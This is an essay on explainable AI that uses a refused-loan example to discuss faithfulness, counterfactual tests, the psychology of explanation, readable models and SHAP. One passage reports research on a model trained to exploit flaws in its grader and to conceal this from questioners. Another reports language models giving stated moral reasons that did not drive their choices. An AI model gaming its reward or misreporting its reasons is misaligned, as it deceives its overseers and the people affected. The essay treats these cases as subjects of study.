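# Explaining AI systems: should people explain the machines, or should machines explain themselves?

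## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Until recently, most of the people working on it were computer scientists, but a conference at Bielefeld University in Germany on 23 and 24 June 2022 approached it from the social sciences. The organisers, the sociologist Elena Esposito and the media scholar Tobias Matzner, called the conference "Explaining Machines", which can mean either that people explain machines or that machines do the explaining. In Bielefeld University's *Humans explaining self-explaining machines* (2022), Esposito added a third possibility, "or maybe both at the same time".

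TRR 318, the research centre that hosted the event, counted about fifty guests. The speakers included legal scholars, sociologists and a philosopher of the internet. Matzner invited this mixture because he thought an explanation that only computer scientists can follow would have little social or political effect. He wanted doctors, retirees and schoolchildren involved in the process too. Esposito (2023) wrote in *Explaining Machines*, her introduction to the published papers, that the ambiguity was deliberate and the question still open. She also asked what explanation means for a digital system, and to whom it is owed.

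### Why a trained network is opaque

A conventional program is a list of instructions. If a bank's programmers write "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income", a clerk can find that line and repeat it to the customer. A neural network consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Engineers write this procedure but not the behaviour it produces, which is spread across the weights instead of stated in a line that a clerk could read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result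 as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

A model is opaque when the people who use it, and often the people who built it, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity in this sense has nothing to do with secrecy. A developer can print out every weight and still not understand the model, because a single weight means almost nothing by itself. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to do several unrelated jobs.

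Opacity comes in degrees. OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, and could then identify the few parts that match a closing quotation mark to the opening one. But their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports difficulty keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and large commercial models have billions.

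### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a trained neural network to score loan applications from 0 to 1, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. The average applicant scores 0.60. One applicant scores 0.42, and the bank turns her down. The network takes in only two things about her, her income and her debt. (The case is invented, and a real credit model would take in far more, but two inputs keep the arithmetic short.)

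Her score is 0.08 below the threshold and 0.18 below the average, so "why?" is ambiguous. She may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her, or why the network rated her so much lower than the typical applicant. A modest cut in her debt might close the gap to the threshold but leave most of the gap to the average.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) calls the party that gives an explanation the explainer and the person who receives it the explainee. The explainer may account for its own decision or someone else's, so the term fits both readings of the Bielefeld title. The refused loan has at least four possible explainers.

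- The developer who trained the network knows the training data and can open the network up, though she has probably never heard of this applicant.
- The loan officer has met the applicant and knows the bank's policy, but all he sees of the model is the number 0.42.
- A second program can run the network over and over on slightly altered applications and summarise what moves the score.
- The model itself could do it, on one condition. A network that turns two numbers into a third has no means of writing a sentence, so the bank would need to have used a language model, which will answer a request for its reasons in fluent prose.

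Explainees also differ in what they want to know, so a single written explanation is unlikely to serve them all. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observe that the builder of a system wants to know whether it works as intended, while a person affected by its decisions wants to know whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time.

### Transparency, explainability and two kinds of explanation

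Writers in the field use their main terms loosely and often interchangeably, as the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge at the start of their technical specification on the subject. Two of these terms are worth distinguishing.

A system is transparent if a suitably skilled person can inspect and follow its workings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict definition in which a person could take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A points table with one row for income and one for debt would meet this definition. Lipton adds that a model's size can matter more than its type. A rule list of thousands of lines may be harder to follow than a small neural network, even though each line is in plain English.

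Explainability is the capacity of a system to be made understandable to a given audience, with or without transparency. The ISO/IEC definition also turns on the audience: the system must enable "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. A printout of the weights might help the developer a little and would be useless to the applicant. A short letter from the loan officer could be perfectly clear to her while nobody at the bank understood the network at all. (Whether the letter would be true is another matter.)

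A post-hoc explanation comes after the output and is produced by a separate process. The second program in the loan example works this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the most common method, which is to fit a very simple model to the complicated one's behaviour on cases close to a single decision. The simple model might show that for applicants much like this one, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by a fixed amount. That can be accurate for her but badly wrong for someone with three times her income, and a lay reader cannot tell where it stops being accurate.

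A self-explanation is an account of a model's behaviour or workings that the same model produces. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) counts as self-explanations both the reasons a language model gives for an answer and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Lipton would argue that a self-explanation can be useful even if nobody can see the mechanism behind the answer, because people are in the same position. A loan officer who refuses a customer can give reasons that may be useful, but they don't show how his brain arrived at the refusal.

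### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is still a standard reference for the distinction.

Lipton recounts the case of a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them had died. "Low risk, because he has asthma" is a faithful explanation of the model's output, but any doctor would reject it. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive. The explanation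 was valuable even though it was unconvincing, because it revealed this problem.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) documents the reverse with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures, which is a respectable position in moral philosophy. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men. A principle against active measures would have produced the same choice both times, so that principle alone did not determine the first answer. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, behaved similarly on the same question.

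In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) recall the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden inside. Its maker, Wolfgang von Kempelen, opened the cabinet to show audiences the gears, and they argue that this display was the most convincing part of the act.

In the bank's case, "your debt is too high for your income" is plausible because people expect banks to give that reason, and it would be just as plausible if the network had ignored debt. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because readers who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases like that of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but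 false account of how the model reached it. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

### The counterfactual test

If researchers cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, they can test it by intervening on the model. The basic test is to remove the factor the explanation names, keep everything else the same, and run the model again to see whether the output changes.

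If the explanation for the refusal cites debt, the tester replaces the applicant's debt with that of an average applicant, leaves her income unchanged, and runs the network again. If the score rises from 0.42 to 0.55, debt made the difference between refusal and approval. If it stays at 0.42, the explanation probably cites something the network did not use. If it rises to 0.47, the bank would still refuse her, but debt clearly lowered the score. A tester who looked only at the decision would then dismiss a partly faithful explanation.

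The test also runs in the other direction: change something, and if the output changes, check whether the new explanation mentions it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of their examples starts from a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra. Given the sentence "A tall person in a suit", the model answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither supports nor contradicts it. The researchers' editing program then inserted one word to make it "a blue suit", and the answer flipped to "contradiction", which is reasonable. But the explanation that came with the new answer was "A man is not a tall person." It contains nothing about blue. In their notation, W is the set of inserted words that flipped the prediction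 and ê′ is the explanation given afterwards, and the rule is

if W ∩ ê′ = ∅, then ê′ is unfaithful.

If an explanation includes none of the words that made the difference, it has left out the cause. Using this editor and random insertions, the researchers found unfaithful explanations in up to 59% of test cases on one dataset. The models were small, even for 2023, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only explanations of altered inputs and detects only the unfaithfulness that the editor's changes can reveal.

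Researchers can apply the same idea to a model's internal states. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the network suggested that it first activated a feature for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld value this procedure because the check does not depend on the explanation, so a wrong explanation could have failed it. However, the procedure takes a great deal of human work for every prompt.

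All of these tests are less clean than they look, partly because it is hard to remove information from an input. Nobody can delete a debt from an application without putting some number in its place, and a debt of zero means that the applicant owes nothing, not that the debt is unknown. An average debt is more sensible, but the choice still affects the result. With text, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, deletion can leave sentences so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Language models are also good at guessing, and some still label a review positive or negative after every word that expresses a feeling has been removed. And because the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, a single changed output may be noise, so the tester has to repeat the run.

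Inputs that work together cause a deeper difficulty. Suppose the network has learned to give a low score to anyone with either a low income or a high debt, and this applicant has both. Replacing either one alone changes nothing, so the test wrongly suggests that neither factor mattered, though together they are the whole reason for the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of inputs among the assumptions behind such tests, and note that it has come under justified scrutiny. Atanasova and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, that an inserted word might flip the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. They expect this to be rare but did not check. A failed test is therefore good evidence against an explanation, provided someone has also tried changing the factors in combination. A passed test shows that the named factor mattered,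 but doesn't rule out that others did too.

### Where the positions divide

There are four main answers to the Bielefeld question. One is that skilled people should explain the machine, either by analysing its inner workings or by building it so that they can understand them. Another is to train machines to explain themselves. Esposito argues for separating explanation from the demand for transparency, while the linguist Katharina Rohlfing, whom Bielefeld University quotes as spokesperson of the research centre, holds that explainer and explainee build an explanation together. Supporters of these answers disagree mainly about whether machines explain themselves accurately, how explanations affect the people who receive them, and who must answer for a decision like the refused loan.

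## How people explain, according to psychology and sociology

All four answers depend on some idea of what a good explanation is, and Miller thinks most AI researchers got their idea from intuition. His review draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. He argues that the specialists who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help anyone else.

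Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, put some numbers on this complaint. They took a list of 23 papers that researchers had put together for a workshop on explainable AI, set aside one that was itself a survey of the psychology, and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no experimental research on human explanation, and just one built its method on such research. Only four tested their explanations on people. It was a quick scan of a short list, as they admit, and a low score didn't always mean naive work, because one team had run its own experiments on how people judge explanations. (Mittelstadt and colleagues later cited the scan as finding that none of the papers used social science, which is stronger than the actual result.)

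Miller takes four main findings from the literature. People explain why one thing happened rather than another, they pick a few causes out of many, they care more about causes than about probabilities, and they address their explanations to a particular person.

### Facts and foils

According to most of the philosophers and psychologists in Miller's review, people who ask "why did this happen?" mean "why did this happen rather than that?" Miller calls what happened the fact and what the questioner expected the foil, terms that come from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability).

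The refused applicant could have other foils in mind besides approval and the average applicant's score. She might ask why the bank refused her but lent to her brother, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. If her brother has the same debt and a higher income, income explains the difference between them, and her debt does not, however large it is. If she had the same income last year but less debt, her debt explains the change. The explanation depends on which question she asks, though her score is 0.42 either way. Peter Lipton's rule is to cite something that helped cause the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This makes explaining easier, because the bank needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not everything that went into the score.

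People tend to leave the foil unsaid. Miller and colleagues give the example of a man who opens a window because he is hot. His reason explains why he didn't leave the window shut, but not why he didn't turn on the air conditioner, since being hot is just as good a reason to do that. A human listener can often work out the foil from the wording or tone of voice. A program has to ask for it or guess, and Miller suggests guessing that the questioner is thinking of the normal case. For the loan, the program would then compare her with the average applicant, though she probably cares more about the threshold.

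Van Bouwel and Weber, whose objection Miller reports, disagree that there is always a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that a proper answer then has to trace an unbroken chain of causes.

### Choosing among the causes

Even simple events have many causes. Miller describes a story from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but a diagram of its causes contains more than 20 events. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read that Jones took an unusual route home tended to imagine him taking a different route, and those who had read that he left early tended to imagine him leaving later. People asked to imagine themselves in the teenager's family more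 often changed something the teenager had done.

Other experiments in the review suggest that people favour causes that are recent, deliberate or socially inappropriate. They also prefer abnormal causes to normal ones. For example, the space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is present at every launch, so people cite the faulty seals.

The choice of which cause to mention can shift the blame, even when everything in an explanation is true. Many things contributed to the refused loan, including the training data, the applicant's salary, the bank's choice of 0.50 as the threshold and, say, a car she bought on credit in March. The car would be the obvious cause to mention in a letter because the purchase was recent, unusual and her own decision. It may well be a true cause, but at a threshold of 0.40 the bank would have lent her the money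 despite the car, and a letter about the car draws attention away from that.

Chockler and Halpern, two computer scientists whose work Miller summarises, proposed a way to measure this kind of responsibility. Count the smallest number of other changes, N, that somebody would have to make before the outcome depended on a given cause. The responsibility of that cause is then

1 / (N + 1).

This helps with the case that the simple counterfactual test got wrong, where either her low income or her high debt was enough for a low score. If somebody first raises her income, the decision depends on her debt, so N is 1 and debt gets a responsibility of 1/2. Income gets 1/2 by the same reasoning. People's judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams play a game in which each player counted triangles, then asked them how responsible each player was for the result. The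 formula predicted their ratings better than a simple counterfactual rule.

### Probabilities and the pregnant patient

A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. Miller uses this example to argue that statistics make poor explanations without a cause. If the bank told the loan applicant that people with her profile often default, she would probably want to know why, too. The network may not contain the reason, since it learned from past loans that certain profiles and defaults go together.

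Miller (2021), in *Explainable AI*, the slides for a talk, goes further with a patient who has gained weight and suffers from fatigue and nausea. Her doctor considers three separate causes. She may have stopped exercising (80% likely), which would explain the weight, and she may have mononucleosis (50%), which would explain the fatigue, and a stomach virus (50%), which would explain the nausea. Alternatively, she may be pregnant (15%), which would explain everything. If the three separate causes are independent, the probability that she has all of them is

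0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20.

That is higher than 0.15, yet people tend to prefer pregnancy as the explanation.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the three causes are independent. Mononucleosis, for example, can easily make someone too tired to exercise. Without any assumption about how the causes are related, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, so it could be above or below 0.15.

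The example comes from an experiment that Read and Marcus-Newhall reported in 1993, about a woman called Cheryl with much the same symptoms. Their participants rated pregnancy above the three separate causes. But as Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, the experiment gave them no probabilities. When participants estimated the probabilities themselves, the product of their figures for the three causes was lower than their figure for pregnancy. So they may simply have picked the explanation they thought more likely.

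Lombrozo wanted to separate simplicity from probability, so she invented some diseases. Her participants read about an alien with two symptoms on a planet of 750 aliens. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. She told 144 students how common each disease was, with different numbers for different groups, and asked for the most satisfying explanation. In one group, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 73 aliens have both of those, so the pair is likelier by roughly three to two. Even so, 61% of the students chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, 39% still did. (To check the independence assumption, Lombrozo asked 20 other students whether having one disease makes a second more or less likely. They split evenly, but she hadn't given them the option of saying "neither".)

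As a group, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation started with a four-to-one advantage, and then they adjusted for the frequencies about as much as they should have. For instance, when the pair of diseases is twice as likely as the single disease, this advantage raises the odds for the single disease from 1:2 to 2:1. At those odds, 67% of students should choose it, which matches the result. If the same advantage applied to Miller's patient, the odds for pregnancy would rise from 3:4 to 3:1.

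But the preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for people. In a further experiment, she told students that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and only 17% chose the single one. Miller's heading for this finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is therefore too strong. The preference also depends on the structure of the problem. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, which tested 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as in the alien problem. It was modest when two causes combined to produce one effect, and it reversed under another arrangement. A refused loan is one effect, so the preference for a single cause may be weaker there than in the medical examples.

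Lombrozo also found that choosing an explanation can distort people's memory of the evidence. She showed students samples of aliens instead of giving them totals, then asked how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, and the others estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

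### Explanation as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton's *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991) combines contrast cases with the constraints of ordinary conversation. According to Miller, Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer works out what caused the event, then conveys it to someone else in a way that fills a gap in that person's knowledge, so a complete and accurate list of causes completes only the first stage.

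For the second stage, Hilton borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt their explanations to the listener. They gave participants a report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Some believed that this person already knew about George's character, while others believed that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite whatever they thought the listener didn't know. Similarly, a loan officer would mention the bank's threshold to an applicant who knows her debts but doesn't know that the bank uses one.

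Irrelevant detail can also weaken an explanation. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both directions, apparently because people assumed the facts were there for a reason. The effect disappeared when Tetlock and his colleagues told participants that a random process had selected the information. A bank that lists forty accurate factors in its letter could easily hide the one that made the difference.

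The listener's view of the speaker also matters. Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that contained false presuppositions. People later remembered these as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Miller expects people to be wary of an AI system's explanations because they will know the purpose is to win their trust. But people could instead trust the explanations if they think of a computer as a bystander with no stake in the matter.

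### Reasons and causes

People explain a deliberate act differently from an accident. We ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but not for falling over. The psychologist Bertram Malle built a theory around this distinction, and Miller recommends the theory to designers of AI systems. In Malle's terms, a reason is a belief or desire that a person acted on. A cause is whatever brought about a behaviour, whether or not the person had it in mind.

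People also explain intentional acts in other ways. They may cite the background to a person's reasons, such as upbringing or mood, which tends to make the person look less rational. Or they may say what allowed the act to succeed.

If a loan officer refuses an application on his own judgement, his reasons are that he believes the customer won't repay and he wants to avoid a loss. On any ordinary view, the output of the network that turns income and debt into 0.42 has only causes, not reasons. But people readily see intentions where there are none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed this in 1944 with a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, which viewers described in terms of motives and emotions. So an applicant may well accept "the system was concerned about your debt" as a reason, although the large debt figure simply lowered the score.

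Small differences in wording also affect whether a speaker seems to share the belief behind an action. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves room for doubt. Likewise, a loan officer distances himself somewhat from a decision by telling a customer "the model thinks you're a risk" rather than "you're a risk".

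### Tilly's four kinds of reasons

The sociologist Charles Tilly was more interested in the relationship between the person who gives a reason and the person who receives it. In his book *Why?* he distinguished conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts. (He used "reason" for all of these, more broadly than Malle does.) AcaWiki's *Why?*, a summary of the book, arranges them by whether they are popular or specialised, and by whether they apply a formula or describe cause and effect. The bank could use any of them:

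| | Formula | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | Convention: "I'm sorry, we can't help everyone." | Story: "You bought a car in March, and that tipped the balance." |
| Specialised | Code: "Our policy requires a score of at least 0.50." | Technical account: "With average debt, the network would have scored you at 0.55." |

People who work with one kind of explanation often translate it into another. Princeton University Press, Tilly's publisher, gives the example of a doctor who understands an illness through biochemistry but explains it to the patient with conventions and stories. Such translations can go wrong in many ways. In the table, for example, the technical account concerns a number that the network produced, but the story adds an event in the customer's life that was not in the network's input.

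Tilly's scheme also shows that faithfulness is the right test for only some of the reasons people accept. It matters most for stories and technical accounts, because those are claims about what caused the outcome. A convention isn't a serious claim about causes, so no experiment on the network could refute it. Checking a code means finding out whether the rule exists and whether the bank applied it correctly.

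### How well people explain themselves

Research on everyday explanation describes what people say and accept, which may not match what goes on in their heads. Miller writes that folk psychology, the ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, "describes how we think we think". Several well-known experiments suggest that people's explanations can differ widely from their actual thinking.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes many experiments in which people failed to identify what had influenced their behavior. In one, 52 passersby at a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons. When the researchers suggested that position might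 have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves using common theories about what influences what, without observing their own thinking. In a supporting experiment, students judged a job applicant from a file whose contents varied. The students' reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file, but mostly disagreed with the influences the experimenters measured. On this evidence, people can be right about themselves, but often only when the common theory happens to be right.

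By Malle's distinction, the people in the shop may have honestly given their reason, that the pair on the right seemed better made, and missed only the cause behind it. That defence works less well for a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even on a generous count that included later suspicions. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and those for real choices in how emotional,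 specific or certain they were, so the participants' confidence would not have helped anyone tell the real explanations from the invented ones.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied a different weakness, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. They then wrote out step by step how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested their understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. In later studies, the drop was much smaller or absent for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots. The research concerns how well people understand devices rather than themselves, but it applies fairly directly to a loan officer who feels that he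 knows how the scoring system works and has never had to explain it.

### Whether machines should explain as people do

Miller argues that AI systems should explain things the way people do. Because people give machines human traits, Miller predicts that they will expect the usual human kind of explanation and be confused by a system that ignores this. The prediction seems right, but the advice to imitate people works better for some habits of explanation than for others.

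Contrast is a safe human habit to copy. If the bank finds out which foil the applicant has in mind, it can give her a shorter answer that is just as true. Selecting causes by relevance is also fairly safe, as long as the explainer selects from the real causes. Hilton treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and Grice's maxims forbid saying what you believe to be false.

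The preference for simple explanations is riskier. Lombrozo's students often preferred the simpler explanation even when it was less likely, and some then misremembered the evidence in a way that supported it. A system tuned to produce satisfying explanations could have the same effect on its users. Miller recognises that a satisfying explanation may not be true, but he doesn't always put truth first. He writes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, persuading them that a decision was correct might matter more than conveying its true cause, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better if it gets people to act in a positive way. That is hard to accept in the case of the loan, where the bank would like the applicant to go away satisfied but she may need to know whether to challenge the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the same findings about contrast,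 selection and conversation, but want to use them to make decisions easier to contest.

Miller also proposes that an AI system should have a separate, simpler model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation. He concedes that this model might only approximate the original. The proposal is uncomfortably similar to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which one process makes the choice and a theory about such choices supplies the explanation. But a bank can at least run the counterfactual test on its network, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants couldn't rerun their choice with the stockings in a different order.

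## The case for people explaining the machine

The best argument for leaving explanation to people is that they can examine the machine directly. A bank, for example, can copy its network, run the copy on any application and record every number inside it. The examiner doesn't have to rely on the machine's own account, and anyone else with a copy can repeat the examination and find any mistakes.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows why that matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. They also trained it not to admit this when asked. Four teams then tried to work out what the model was up to. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the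 model failed. (The successful teams searched the training data as well as the network, so the contest doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed.)

People can explain a machine by building a model simple enough to read, estimating how much each input contributed to an output, or examining the network's internal parts.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should mostly abandon post-hoc explanations and use models that people can read. An explanation that always matched a black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which group her case is in.

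An explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has worked with, so a second model that uses race might imitate the predictions quite well. The explanation "Predicted to be arrested because he is black" would still be false, because the original model never received his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

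Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one. A defendant could check the three rules against his own record in a minute.

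The comparison between COMPAS and the rule list is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The rule list therefore shows that courts can do without a secret formula, but not that they can do without a complicated one.

Finding a short list that predicts well is hard work for a computer. The algorithm looks for the list that minimises

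(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm can rule out most of them without trying them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models and correcting the data helped more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed errors and false assumptions.

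Rudin gives a theoretical reason in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). One borrower may repay a loan while another with the same income and debts does not, so no model can predict every loan correctly. With data this noisy, a great many different models do about equally well (the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect), and with so many, some are probably simple. Images and language are less noisy. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, for example, and Rudin accepts that very large networks dominate on such problems.

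The argument is strongest for a bank with a table of figures and offers little to a bank that uses a language model. Even for the table, if several short rule lists are equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), one may refuse the applicant while another approves her. She can read exactly which rules led to her refusal, but the list gives no reason why the bank should have used it rather than another.

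The accuracy claim has held up fairly well. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven common machine learning models with seven generalised additive models, which fit one curve per input and add up the results. They found no strict trade-off across twenty tabular datasets. Accuracy could still suffer on a particular dataset, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows in theory that accuracy and interpretability can be related in every possible way. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables that beat the usual interpretable models on nearly all its test datasets, so those models were evidently less accurate than they could have been. But the paper describes its network as interpretable too, so the result hardly supports the case for black boxes.

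The answer can also depend on how one measures accuracy. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, studied predictions of which Portuguese students would fail and what houses in Washington state were worth. Black boxes and readable models did about equally well on general measures, but black boxes were better when the score counted only the top quarter of cases, which is what matters to a school that can help only a quarter of its students. (People in their user study also understood the readable models no better than the black boxes.)

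Readable models have drawbacks too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with black boxes. They found a fairly stable ranking of methods for predicting a quantity, but none for sorting cases into two classes, such as repaid and defaulted loans, where a dataset's characteristics were also little help in choosing a method. Methods that search for the smallest model took much longer to train.

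A bank can build both a black box and a readable model to see which performs better on its own data. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how well a readable model does on the same task.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

A bank that keeps its network can still estimate how much each input contributed to the score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a method for this called SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule to divide a team's winnings among its players, and SHAP treats the inputs as the players.

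Let n be the number of inputs, and let f(S) be the score when the network knows only the inputs in the set S. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i becomes known. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In other words, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the score moves when i turns up, and average over every order.

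For the refused loan there are only four scores to find.

| What the network knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 0.60 |
| Her income only | 0.55 |
| Her debt only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.42 |

(An unknown input takes its average value here, to keep the arithmetic short.) There are two possible orders, so each weight is ½:

income: ½ × (0.55 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.42 − 0.50) = −0.065

debt: ½ × (0.50 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.42 − 0.55) = −0.115

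The two contributions add up to −0.18, the difference between her score and the average applicant's. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing input get no credit, and that an input's credit never fall when a change to the model makes that input matter more. Among rules that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley's meets all three conditions.

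The rule also covers combinations. Her low income alone lowers her score by 0.05 and her high debt alone lowers it by 0.10, which makes 0.15. Together they lower it by a further 0.03, which the rule splits equally between them. (A generalised additive model that matched the first three scores would give her 0.45, because it cannot represent that further 0.03.) The simple counterfactual test failed when either a low income or a high debt was enough to bring the score down to 0.42. In that case, Shapley's rule gives each of them −0.09.

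But people can easily read too much into these numbers. The table shows that with an average income she would have scored 0.50 and got the loan. Someone could wrongly conclude from income's contribution of −0.065 that she would have scored 0.485 and still been refused. The contributions compare her with the average applicant, not with the bank's threshold.

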